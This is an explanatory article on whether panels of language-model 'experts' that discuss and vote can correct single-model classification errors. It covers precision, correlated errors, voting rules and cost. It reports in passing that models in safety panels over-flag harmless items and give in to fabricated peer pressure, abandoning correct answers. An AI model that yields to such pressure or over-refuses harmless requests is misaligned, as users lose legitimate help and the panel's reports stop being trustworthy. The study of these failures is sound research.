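# Panels of simulated experts: can discussion among language models correct a single model's classification errors?

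## What is a simulated expert panel, and which errors is it meant to correct?

A simulated expert panel is a group of language-model instances that label the same item, with a fixed rule combining their labels into one. Researchers usually prompt each instance to judge as a particular kind of specialist, such as a lawyer or a radiologist. Such an instance is called a role-played expert, or persona. The instances label the item separately, read one another's labels and reasons, and may then revise their own labels. Many papers call these rounds multi-agent debate, but deliberation is the broader term, since in many versions no instance argues an assigned side. Researchers build panels because single-pass classification, in which one model reads an item once and labels it, uses less compute but makes errors that are hard to accept.

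One example comes from text coding, which means sorting passages into categories that a researcher has defined. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, an open-source software organisation whose senior members evaluate projects after a probationary period. One category, Policy Compliance, covers emails that judge a project by whether it follows Apache's rules. A member might write, for example, that no written policy demands three releases before a project graduates, and that people should stop citing one. That email would discuss a rule without claiming that the project had kept or broken any, so it would not belong in the category, but a model could easily put it there in a single pass. Dunivin and colleagues call this confusion meta-discussion. When one of them checked 60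 emails that the model had placed under Policy Compliance, a fifth did not belong, and most of those involved meta-discussion.

Philosophers call this the distinction between use and mention, and confusing the two causes errors well beyond office email. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected replies that repeat a false or hateful claim in order to refute it, such as a post explaining that a vaccine is not an "experimental gene therapy". GPT-4, a strong model at the time, labelled about 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation and about 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful. A model can also be misled by individual words when nothing is quoted. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six small open models test items that included the question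 of how to kill a Python process (a running program). Working alone, the average model flagged 36% of the harmless items across the study's six datasets.

### Measuring the errors

A false positive is an item that receives the label without meeting the definition, and a false negative is an item that meets the definition but does not receive the label. Three rates measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, recall is the share of truly positive items that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of truly negative items that are flagged.

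Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 items, of which 100 are truly positive, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It flags 80 of the 100 positives, missing 20, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 negatives. Only 80 of its 170 flags are correct, a precision of 47%, even though it labels 90% of the negatives correctly. Its accuracy, the share of all items labeled correctly, is 89%, which is lower than the 90% that a classifier would score by never flagging anything.

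The cause is the size of the two groups. Ten per cent of a large number can exceed eighty per cent of a small one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, where p is the prevalence, the share of all items that are truly positive:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

With recall and the false-positive rate held at 80% and 10%, precision falls quickly as the category becomes rarer.

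| Truly positive items per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Raising recall would hardly improve precision in the bottom row of the table, where even a classifier that found all ten positives would have a precision of only 9%. To get back to 47%, the classifier in the table would have to cut its false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

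Real classifiers show the same pattern. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used a language model to match passages of online platforms' terms and conditions to categories from the European Union's database of content-moderation decisions. Only 3.8% of the possible matches were correct, so a classifier that never matched anything would have been 96.2% accurate. The language model's accuracy was slightly lower, at 94%, and its precision was 30%.

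Authors use the term "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. Dunivin and colleagues use it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision, and report rates from 8% to 54% across their six categories. In the worked example, that share is 53%, while the false-positive rate as defined above is 10%. Dunivin and colleagues' category for mentors' engagement with a project also had 53% wrong flags. It applied to about 4% of emails in a random sample of 150, and the model flagged about 5%, which implies that the model wrongly flagged only some 2% to 3% of the emails outside the category. The estimate is rough, since 5% of 150 is seven or eight emails, but it shows that when a category is rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong.

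Some models flag too many cases even when true positives are common. In *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of money-laundering detection, a third of the 3,753 transactions were illicit. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, given a few worked examples in its prompt, still misclassified 2,168 of the 2,502 benign transactions. Across the models in that comparison, false positives made up between 39% and 64% of all cases, and false negatives at most 5%.

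Over-flagging is common but not universal. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) had language models label Bengali social-media posts and found the opposite error. On average, the models missed about 37 (80%) of the 46 posts that human annotators considered hateful. They defaulted to the neutral label when the hostility was implicit. A panel that mainly removes doubtful flags would not correct these misses and might add to them.

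A classifier can also produce fewer false positives by flagging less often. Its readiness to flag is called its operating point, and moving it trades false positives against false negatives without making the classifier any better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Small changes of format are enough to move it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under twelve versions of the task. Putting six tweets in each prompt instead of one lowered the share that the models labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. A panel that produces fewer false positives than a single pass may therefore just be flagging less often, which can be ruled out only by checking its recall.

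### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different labels each time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item and pushes the labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which departs consistently from the intended meaning. When a single item is labeled wrongly, a researcher can repeat the prompt to see whether the wrong label persists, as a systematic error would.

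Suppose a model reads the invented email about release rules ten times, wrongly flagging it three times and passing it seven. A single reading has a 30% chance of error, but a majority vote over the ten readings gives the right answer. This procedure, called self-consistency, samples one model several times and takes the majority answer, with no discussion. If the model flags the email all ten times, the majority vote is wrong. Fang and colleagues accordingly recommend repeated sampling to reduce random fluctuation, but not to correct bias.

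Present evidence suggests that much of a model's classification error repeats when the model is asked again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. On the half-correct, half-incorrect version of the test, the ten judgments carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, so the nine repeat judgments together added less than one independent judgment.

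Reiter and colleagues found something similar on tweets. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Three runs of the same model on the same version of the task agreed at a median of 0.91, but agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. Because the runs differed so little, noise between them cannot explain most of the disagreement with humans. Errors that persist across runs can still depend on how the task is phrased or arranged. The same model on two different versions of the task agreed with itself at 0.76, and the estimated share of hate speech in identical tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53% across all combinations of model and version.

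Larger models may also repeat the same errors consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied factual questions and counted an error as self-consistent when fifteen random samples all repeated the model's wrong answer. As models grew from about one billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. More encouragingly, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The study covers question answering with models that are now old, so its rates may not carry over to classification.

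Panels are meant to correct these repeated errors, such as flagging the same email every time. If single-pass mistakes were mostly random, a majority vote over a few extra samples would deal with them without roles or discussion. Advocates of panels hope that an instance given a different role will read the email differently, or that one instance will point out the missing claim about the project and the others will accept the point. Both hopes require at least some difference between the members. If a shared bias leads all of them to make the same mistake, that mistake may go unchallenged.

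### What counts as the correct label

All of these measures compare the classifier's output with a reference label, also called the gold label, which often comes from a small panel of people who had to agree on it. For the Apache emails, two expert coders labelled 120 messages independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The human labels in the benchmark that Zhang and Martinez used came from at least two annotators, with a third to adjudicate.

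Such standards can change. Dunivin and colleagues recognised meta-discussion as a distinct problem only after seeing many of the model's mistakes. They then tightened the rule for human coders to count an email only if it uses the theme to support a claim about the project, and corrected some of their earlier gold labels. An email like the invented one could have been a borderline positive under the looser rule and a false positive under the stricter one, even if the model labelled it the same way.

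Reference labels also have gaps. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives from a system that tags biomedical concepts in text. In 17% of them, the passage supported the tag but the human annotators had omitted it. Most of the rest were real errors in which the model had inferred a broader claim from a partial cue. The sample covered only 20 passages, but if a similar proportion held in the worked example, about 16 of the 90 false flags would be correct, and precision would rise from 47% to 56% with no change to the classifier.

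Some categories have no single right answer, however carefully the labels are checked. Reiter and colleagues make this point about offensive language and hate speech, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* lists three explanations for its classifier's disagreements that its design could not separate: an unclear category, a mistaken classifier, or an unreliable annotator. "Error" in this field therefore means disagreement with a particular reference under a particular definition. This is adequate for comparing a panel with a single pass on the same items, but it is a weak basis for claims about small improvements, especially where human coders disagree, because a panel that moves closer to the reference may only have moved closer to one group's reading of an ambiguous rule.

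### Origins and rival views

A simulated expert panel is modeled on the human committee. Courts and medical boards rely on discussion to correct individual misjudgment, and in the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, experts revise their estimates after seeing their colleagues' anonymous answers. The version for language models took shape in 2023. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) had several copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and update their own, usually with three copies and two rounds. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) addressed a weakness of self-review, which is that once a model is confident of a wrong answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas. It had debaters argue against each other, with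 a judge to manage the exchange and obtain a final answer.

Researchers began early on to add role prompting to these designs, which means telling a model who it is supposed to be. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a team of model "referees" with different assigned roles. Its designers took the idea from the observation that human annotators assess text better when they work together. The literature then grew quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 qualifying papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although its search ended in July of that year. It also found no agreed definition of debate, since the founding papers differ on whether the models must reach consensus and whether a judge presides.

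Nor is there agreement on whether it works, and three answers now have defenders.

Du and colleagues reported cases in which every copy of a model began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one after discussion. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that discussion can correct errors when the models are asked to pool evidence instead of trying to win or to agree.

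Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that debate did no better than self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over one model's sampled answers, when both used the same number of responses. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) attribute most of debate's apparent gains to majority voting alone.

Discussion can lead models to make the same error. When Hu and Qu showed all six of their models the same message, in which invented peers called a harmless item unsafe, the majority vote flagged every harmless item in the evaluation.

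## How does a panel label one item, step by step?

Panels vary in their details, but most follow some version of this procedure:

1. Write a definition of the category and a role for each member.
2. Have each member label the item alone, giving a reason and a confidence score.
3. Show the members one another's labels, reasons or both.
4. Ask each member to keep or revise its label.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the members agree or the rounds run out.
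6. Combine the final labels by a vote, a consensus rule or a judge.

As an illustration, a panel decides whether the invented email about release rules belongs under Policy Compliance. The members' statements below are also invented.

### Writing the definition and the roles

Suppose the definition says that an email counts only if it uses a rule to support a claim about a project. In this example, the three members play a governance specialist, a linguist and a project mentor. A designer can choose such roles by hand or have a model generate them for each item, but 54% of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued gave the members no persona. Some designers also assign each member a position to defend, as in courtroom panels with a prosecution and a defence.

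The definition of the label may matter more than the roles. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) built a panel that detects sexist posts and tested its six members with increasingly detailed prompts, scoring each on ICM, a measure of agreement with the human labels. Expanding a one-line role into a fuller persona, with brief instructions for analysing the post, changed the score by between −0.01 and +0.04. Adding the definition of sexism then raised it by 0.10 to 0.14. That definition includes posts that describe or criticise sexism as well as sexist posts, which a model could hardly guess from the word "sexist" alone.

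### Collecting first-round labels

The governance specialist flags the email with 0.7 confidence because it discusses a rule about graduation. The mentor also flags it, with 0.6 confidence, because such arguments usually arise when a project is about to graduate. The linguist decides against flagging it, with 0.8 confidence, because the writer mentions a rule only to deny that it exists and makes no claim about any project. A majority vote at this point would produce a false positive.

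The members first work alone so that one early answer does not steer the rest. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested three-member panels on question answering, mostly with the open model Llama 3 8B. In the default setup, members spoke in turn, and later members tended to polish the first answer instead of offering their own. When every member had to draft an answer before any discussion, accuracy on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

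### Sharing and revising

In the second round, the governance specialist reads the linguist's reason, looks for a claim about a project, finds none and withdraws the flag. The mentor keeps the flag but lowers its confidence to 0.5. The panel now votes two to one against flagging, so discussion has corrected the first-round majority.

The linguist might have given in to the majority if the prompt had shown that two of the three experts had flagged the email. In Hu and Qu's experiment, this pressure was so strong that a message about invented peers made the vote flag every harmless item. A designer can weaken the pressure by hiding names and vote counts and passing on only the reasons, although a reason often reveals the label.

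Withholding the answers can also reduce accuracy. When Kaesberg and colleagues let members exchange reasoning but not final answers, average accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 58.3% to 51.9%. When members saw only the previous round's solutions, without any conversation, it rose to 65.7%. The final answers were more alike in the first case and more varied in the second, and Kaesberg and colleagues suspect that this variety improves accuracy. They tested the idea on only one dataset with a small model, so the finding is tentative.

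Designers also choose whether members speak in turn, as in 42% of the designs surveyed by Motger and colleagues, or simultaneously, as in 47%. Speaking in turn lets each member respond to the previous one, but the first speaker can anchor the others. If the governance specialist opened every round, the case for flagging would always come first. Simultaneous replies avoid this anchoring and let the model calls run in parallel. Motger and colleagues found that few studies of sequential debate control for speaking order.

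Some panels discuss an item only if the first-round labels differ. This saves calls on easy items, but no member questions a unanimous mistake. If all three members had flagged the email, the panel would have returned the false positive without discussion.

### The Delphi method and its copy

Anonymous sharing comes from the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three features of the method. Experts give their opinions individually and anonymously, usually by questionnaire. A coordinator feeds the opinions back in rounds, usually as statistical summaries. The group's answer is a statistic, such as the median, rather than a negotiated statement.

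*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts fill in four successive questionnaires. The coordinator reports the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend or reconsider their answer. The experts never argue face to face, so rank and eloquence have less influence.

Dalkey reports that opinions usually converge from round to round, but convergence doesn't show that they are correct. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted it replaced with more rigorous questionnaire techniques.

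*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces both the experts and the coordinator with language models. Its panels estimate quantities, such as the probability that an attack succeeds, but the same steps apply to labels. Five personas, including a malware engineer and a compliance officer, each give an estimate and a written reason. A mediator model then summarises the range of estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values, without identifying which persona holds which view. The personas revise their estimates once, and the panel reports the mean or median of the revised estimates.

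The panels' estimates correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, but those runs used a single round, so they did not test the effect of discussion. Lorenz and Fritz used two-round panels to repeat earlier studies of human experts. One study asked how likely someone with a model's help would be to succeed in developing malware. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

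In a study of ransomware, the mediator's summary mostly removed the differences between personas running on the same model, which fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. The same persona running on different models still differed by 4.4 points, down from 4.8.

One question in that study shows how a correct minority can give in to the majority. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment, but four of the five members in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, the fifth member dropped to $275,000.

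The members' written reasons never mentioned the two readings, so the summary could not convey the disagreement. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the member in the same position kept its answer and wrote that the others were probably mixing payment size with the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every member of both panels gave a first answer within 6% of $550,000, an agreement that discussion of the original question had not produced.

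### Stopping and deciding

After the second round, two members say the email doesn't belong in the category and one says it does, so a majority vote leaves it out. A panel that required unanimity would hold another round, while a panel with a judge would have the judge read the arguments and decide. The survey by Motger and colleagues found that the members decided collectively in 52% of designs and a judge decided in 39%. Among the 97 designs with a formal decision rule, majority voting was the most common (46%), followed by consensus (21%).

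Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules with three consensus rules. Under voting, members choose among several proposed answers. Under consensus, they work on one shared answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accept it, depending on the rule. The table gives average scores in per cent for Llama 3 8B, with a single model reasoning step by step for comparison.

| Test | Single model | Voting | Consensus |
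|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests but lost by 13.2 points on the three reasoning tests, almost entirely because of SQuAD and MuSR. The gap on GPQA is smaller than the variation between runs.

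The voting averages exclude approval voting, which lets members back as many answers as they like. Members often backed all of them, and 59% of the discussions that used approval voting ended without a decision.

The voting and consensus panels differed in how long they talked as well as in their decision rule. Voting panels had to talk for three rounds before their first vote and averaged 3.38 rounds, while consensus panels could stop after one round and averaged 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, adding members to voting panels slightly raised their accuracy, but adding rounds slightly lowered it, so longer discussion probably doesn't explain why voting did better on that dataset.

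None of the six tests involves deciding whether an item meets a definition. The closest match is the SQuAD questions that the text doesn't answer, where a panel should decline to answer, much as it should reject a false positive. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and stricter consensus did better still, but voting did better on questions that the text did answer. A strict rule for accepting a flag might similarly reduce false positives but miss more real cases.

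### A panel for doubtful cases

Alajmi and Pergola's sexism classifier sends only uncertain posts to its panel. A small, three-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on labelled posts, classifies every post first. If its confidence in a label reaches a set threshold, that label stands. Otherwise the post goes to six personas: a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender-studies expert, a person who has experienced sexism and a layperson. When there are more than two categories, a post goes to the panel only if the small model's top two choices are also close in confidence.

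Each persona labels the post separately. A single call then generates the whole discussion, including all six replies and any changes of mind, so the personas do not revise independently. Another call summarises the discussion, and a judge model reads the post and the summary before choosing the final label.

The results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The first row gives F1 for the sexist label, and the other rows give the average F1 across the labels. The middle column adds improvements to the small model's training, such as giving rare categories more weight, and the last column adds the panel.

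| Task | Small model | With better training | With the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST 2025: sexist or not | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.823 |
| EDOS: sexist or not | 0.782 | 0.899 | 0.921 |
| EDOS: four kinds of sexism | 0.594 | 0.628 | 0.742 |
| EDOS: eleven kinds of sexism | 0.372 | 0.419 | 0.590 |

On the two yes-or-no tasks, better training added 4.9 and 11.6 points, and the panel added 1.4 and 2.3. Even without the panel, the small model passed the best earlier system on the EDOS version, at 0.882. The panel helped much more with the finer categories, adding 11.4 and 17.2 points.

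These gains may not come from discussion. The personas and the judge ran on models with about 70 billion parameters, and their prompts contained a definition and worked examples. The single large models in the comparison got a one-line instruction with no definition. No single large model was tested on the same doubtful posts with the full prompt. F1 combines precision and recall, so it cannot show whether the panel mainly removed false positives or found missed cases.

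The gains were uneven across categories. F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.93 for condescending advice, which had only 14 test posts, but fell from 0.41 to 0.19 for posts supporting the mistreatment of individual women. The second category depends on a fine distinction between blaming a victim and neutrally describing a risk. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the small model had learned the annotators' convention from its training data, while the personas brought in other readings.

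The two worked examples show little persuasion. In one, the small model wrongly flagged a post about Bill Gates's appearance in a dream. All six personas rejected the flag in the first round and did not change their minds, so a simple vote would have corrected the error without discussion. In the other, five personas called a post about a reality-show contestant sexist. The legal expert disagreed because the post met no legal threshold for harassment, although the prompt used a different definition. Nobody changed their label after the discussion, but four of the five in the majority became more confident and the legal expert became less confident.

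### One model trained on panel transcripts

Because panels are expensive to run, some researchers have trained one model to imitate a whole discussion. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the task of deciding which of two answers to a prompt is better. The researchers first ran a real panel on 20,000 pairs of answers that humans had judged. Three speakers judged each pair separately and discussed it only if they disagreed. If they still could not agree, a final judge decided. The researchers kept about 8,500 transcripts in which the panel's verdict matched the human one and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write such transcripts itself.

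They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The model earned the largest reward for a correct verdict and smaller ones for productive discussion and for stopping early when the speakers were unanimous and right. It lost points if the discussion overturned a correct first-round majority.

On RewardBench, a test of such verdicts, the trained model scored 91.3%, up from 86.2% before training but below the real panel's 94.5%. It took 1.5 minutes per 100 items, while the panel took 2.9. The panel's models had 260 billion parameters in total.

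Qian and colleagues also tested whether the discussion in the transcripts was useful for training. Before any reinforcement learning, a model trained on separate evaluations and a majority vote scored 88.5% on RewardBench and 78.6% on RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences in content. A model trained on full discussions scored 89.5% and 83.8%. The model therefore learned something from the discussions that it did not learn from the separate evaluations, at least on RM-Bench.

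It is less clear that the trained model deliberates. When one of its simulated speakers changed a vote, the final verdict was correct 91.0% of the time on RewardBench and 85.7% on RM-Bench. Qian and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from random changes. But the model was right on 91.3% and 87.5% of all items, so its verdicts were no more accurate when a vote changed. Disputed items are probably harder than average, so these results may still be good, but they do not measure how many wrong votes became right.

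Keeping only transcripts with correct verdicts does not guarantee correct reasoning. In one example from the real panel, a speaker favoured the wrong one of two short programs, then switched after a colleague warned that it mishandled negative numbers. The warning was mistaken, because the program skips negative numbers before they could cause that problem. The program had a different flaw, which the speakers also mentioned, so the verdict was correct even though a bad argument helped produce it.

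### Counting the calls

A panel with K members and T rounds needs K × T model calls per item, counting the first-round labels as round one. A judge adds one call, and a mediator that summarises every round but the last adds T − 1. Scalable Delphi, with five members, two rounds and a mediator, needs 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 calls per question. One of its repeated studies had five questions and used 55 calls to GPT-5.1, which cost $1.69. The sexism panel needs nine calls per escalated post: six for the first-round labels and one each for the discussion, the summary and the judge.

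The text to be read grows faster than the number of calls, because every member reads every other member's answers. Let p be the length of the prompt, including the item, and a the length of one answer. If members see the full transcript, each of them reads the prompt and K × (t − 1) earlier answers in round t. Over all rounds, the panel reads:

total = K × T × p + K² × a × T × (T − 1) / 2

The table assumes a prompt of 600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and answers of 150 tokens, with no judge or mediator.

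| Members | Rounds | Calls | Tokens read, full transcript | Tokens read, last round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9,450 | 8,100 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 27,000 | 21,600 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 72,000 | 39,600 |

Expanding a three-round panel from three members to six doubles the number of model calls but nearly triples the amount of text the models read. Showing members only the last round, or passing on a summary, slows this growth, though a summary can omit the one reason that mattered. Motger and colleagues found that 86% of designs pass messages on word for word and 11% summarise them.

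Models that reason at length before answering can generate far more tokens than they read. In Lorenz and Fritz's runs on one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-5.1 read about 900 tokens per call and generated about 10,000, nearly all of them reasoning. In such cases, the number of calls affects total token use more than the length of the transcript does.

Discussing only the items on which members disagree reduces that number. A three-member panel with two rounds and a judge makes seven calls per item if it discusses everything. If members disagree on only a fifth of items, and only those go to the second round and the judge, the average falls to 3.8. Sending only doubtful items to a panel can save more. If the sexism classifier sent a tenth of its posts to a panel, it would average 1.9 calls per post, though 0.9 of those would go to the much larger models.

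## When can voting or discussion correct an error in principle?

A panel can correct a member's error by outvoting that member or by giving it reasons that lead it to change its answer. Probability theory shows what voting and discussion can each achieve, and under which assumptions.

### Voting when errors are independent

Suppose three members read an email that doesn't belong in the category, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging it, whatever the others do. A majority vote flags the email if exactly two members err or if all three do:

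3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If the email does belong and each member has an 80% chance of flagging it, the same calculation gives the majority a recall of 89.6%. Voting improves both rates at once, which a single classifier cannot do by changing its operating point.

Larger panels do better still. With nine such members, the majority would wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of negatives. This is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785: if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. In Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, the error of N voters who are each right with probability p has this upper bound:

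majority error ≤ exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

For members who are right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.03% at 25 members.

The theorem also implies that voting makes an error more likely when each member is more likely to be wrong than right. If each member has a 70% chance of wrongly flagging the email about release rules, a majority of three has a 78% chance of doing so, and a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong.

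### Choosing the voting rule

A panel can also use a stricter or looser rule than majority voting. If it flags an item only when all three members do, its false-positive rate is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If one flag is enough, the rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The table applies each rule to the earlier example of 1,000 items, of which 100 are truly positive.

| Rule | False-positive rate | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision |
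|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 10% | 80% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Any one of three flags | 27.1% | 99.2% | 99 | 244 | 29% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 89.6% | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| All three flag | 0.1% | 51.2% | 51 | 1 | 98% |

A designer can therefore remove nearly all false positives without any discussion, but will miss almost half the real cases. Moving from a majority to unanimity removes about 24 false positives and adds about 38 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a false positive is more than 1.6 times as bad as a miss. Letting any one member flag an item is worthwhile only if a miss is about 23 times as bad as a false positive.

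The same trade-off appears with real models. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) drew panels of one to six members from six open models and had them judge 492 database queries written by the same six models, so every panel judged some of its own members' queries. A panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Some single models accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. The largest gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong queries was just under 40 percentage points for a single model and only slightly higher for pairs and trios. Much of the fall in false acceptances therefore came from strictness rather than better judgment.

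### When members make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption for members that run on one model, or on several models with similar training data. The correlation between two members' errors, r, is 0 if an error by one gives no clue about the other, and 1 if both err on exactly the same items. Averaging N independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by N. If every pair of members has correlation r, the average has (1 + (N − 1)r) times that variance. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is the effective number of votes:

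effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula from survey statistics to nine models from seven families. On a test of choosing the better of two answers, r was 0.44, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. As a panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, so adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.3.

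The effective number of votes doesn't translate directly into accuracy. The formula describes an average of standardised errors, whereas a majority vote depends only on which side has more members (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed each of its members. Kohli's nine-model panel scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%.

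How much voting helps depends on how the errors are spread over the items. Fortuna and Bertalanič consider members that are separate samples from one model. For them, r measures how much the chance of error varies between items:

r = variance of the error probability across items / (e × (1 − e))

Here e is the average error rate. Suppose that 90 of the 900 negatives in the example are confusing, like the email about release rules, and that each member has a 70% chance of flagging each of these and a 1 in 30 chance of flagging each of the other 810. A single member makes 63 + 27 = 90 false flags on average, which is still 10% of the negatives, but r is 0.44 instead of 0.

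| Members voting by majority | False-positive rate if all negatives are alike (r = 0) | False-positive rate with 90 confusing negatives (r = 0.44) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 9.0% |

Voting removes nearly all the scattered errors on the ordinary emails but makes errors on the confusing ones more likely, which is why nine members do worse than three. With still more members, the error rate would return to 10%, because the vote settles on the model's most common label for each email, whether or not that label is right.

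If r is 1, the members are wrong on the same items, and every voting rule gives the same result as asking one of them. Even when r is lower, all the members can be wrong on some items, and no voting rule can choose the correct label if no member has proposed it. In one of Kohli's tests, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

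### Voting rules for correlated errors

Members may share more errors on negatives than on positives, or the reverse. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied how this affects the choice of voting rule. Their panels aim to accept good proposals (positives here) and reject bad ones (negatives).

In their model, each vote depends on an underlying score that is partly common to all members and partly individual. A larger panel averages out the individual part but leaves the common part untouched. If a single member's error rate is e, below one half, and the scores have correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is:

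error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a false-positive rate of 10% and ρ = 0.6, about the average that Li and Hai measured on bad cases between open models of different families, the floor is 4.9%. Even unlimited voting would remove only about half of the false positives. (The correlation of the scores, ρ, is not the same quantity as r, the correlation of the errors themselves.)

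Correlation also weakens the stricter and looser rules. A panel that requires unanimous approval accepts more bad proposals than it would if its members' errors were independent, because the members are more likely to be wrong together. For the same reason, a panel that needs only one approval accepts fewer good ones.

If errors correlate more on negatives than on positives, a unanimous vote to flag an item can be weaker evidence than a divided one. Suppose nine members each have an 80% chance of flagging a true positive, independently of one another. Each also flags 10% of the negatives, made up of 3% that all nine flag because of a shared misreading and 7% that each flags independently. Among 100 positives and 900 negatives, about 13 positives and 27 negatives receive all nine flags, so two thirds of the unanimous flags are wrong. About 60 positives receive seven or eight flags, and almost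 no negatives do. Requiring unanimity would therefore keep the shared errors and miss most of the positives.

Li and Hai tested their approach on 174,384 votes by 28 models in four tasks: checking facts, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and telling true answers from common misconceptions. They used half the items to estimate error rates and correlations and to choose how many approvals each panel should require, then measured the loss on the other half. The loss is the sum of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, weighted by how serious and how frequent each is.

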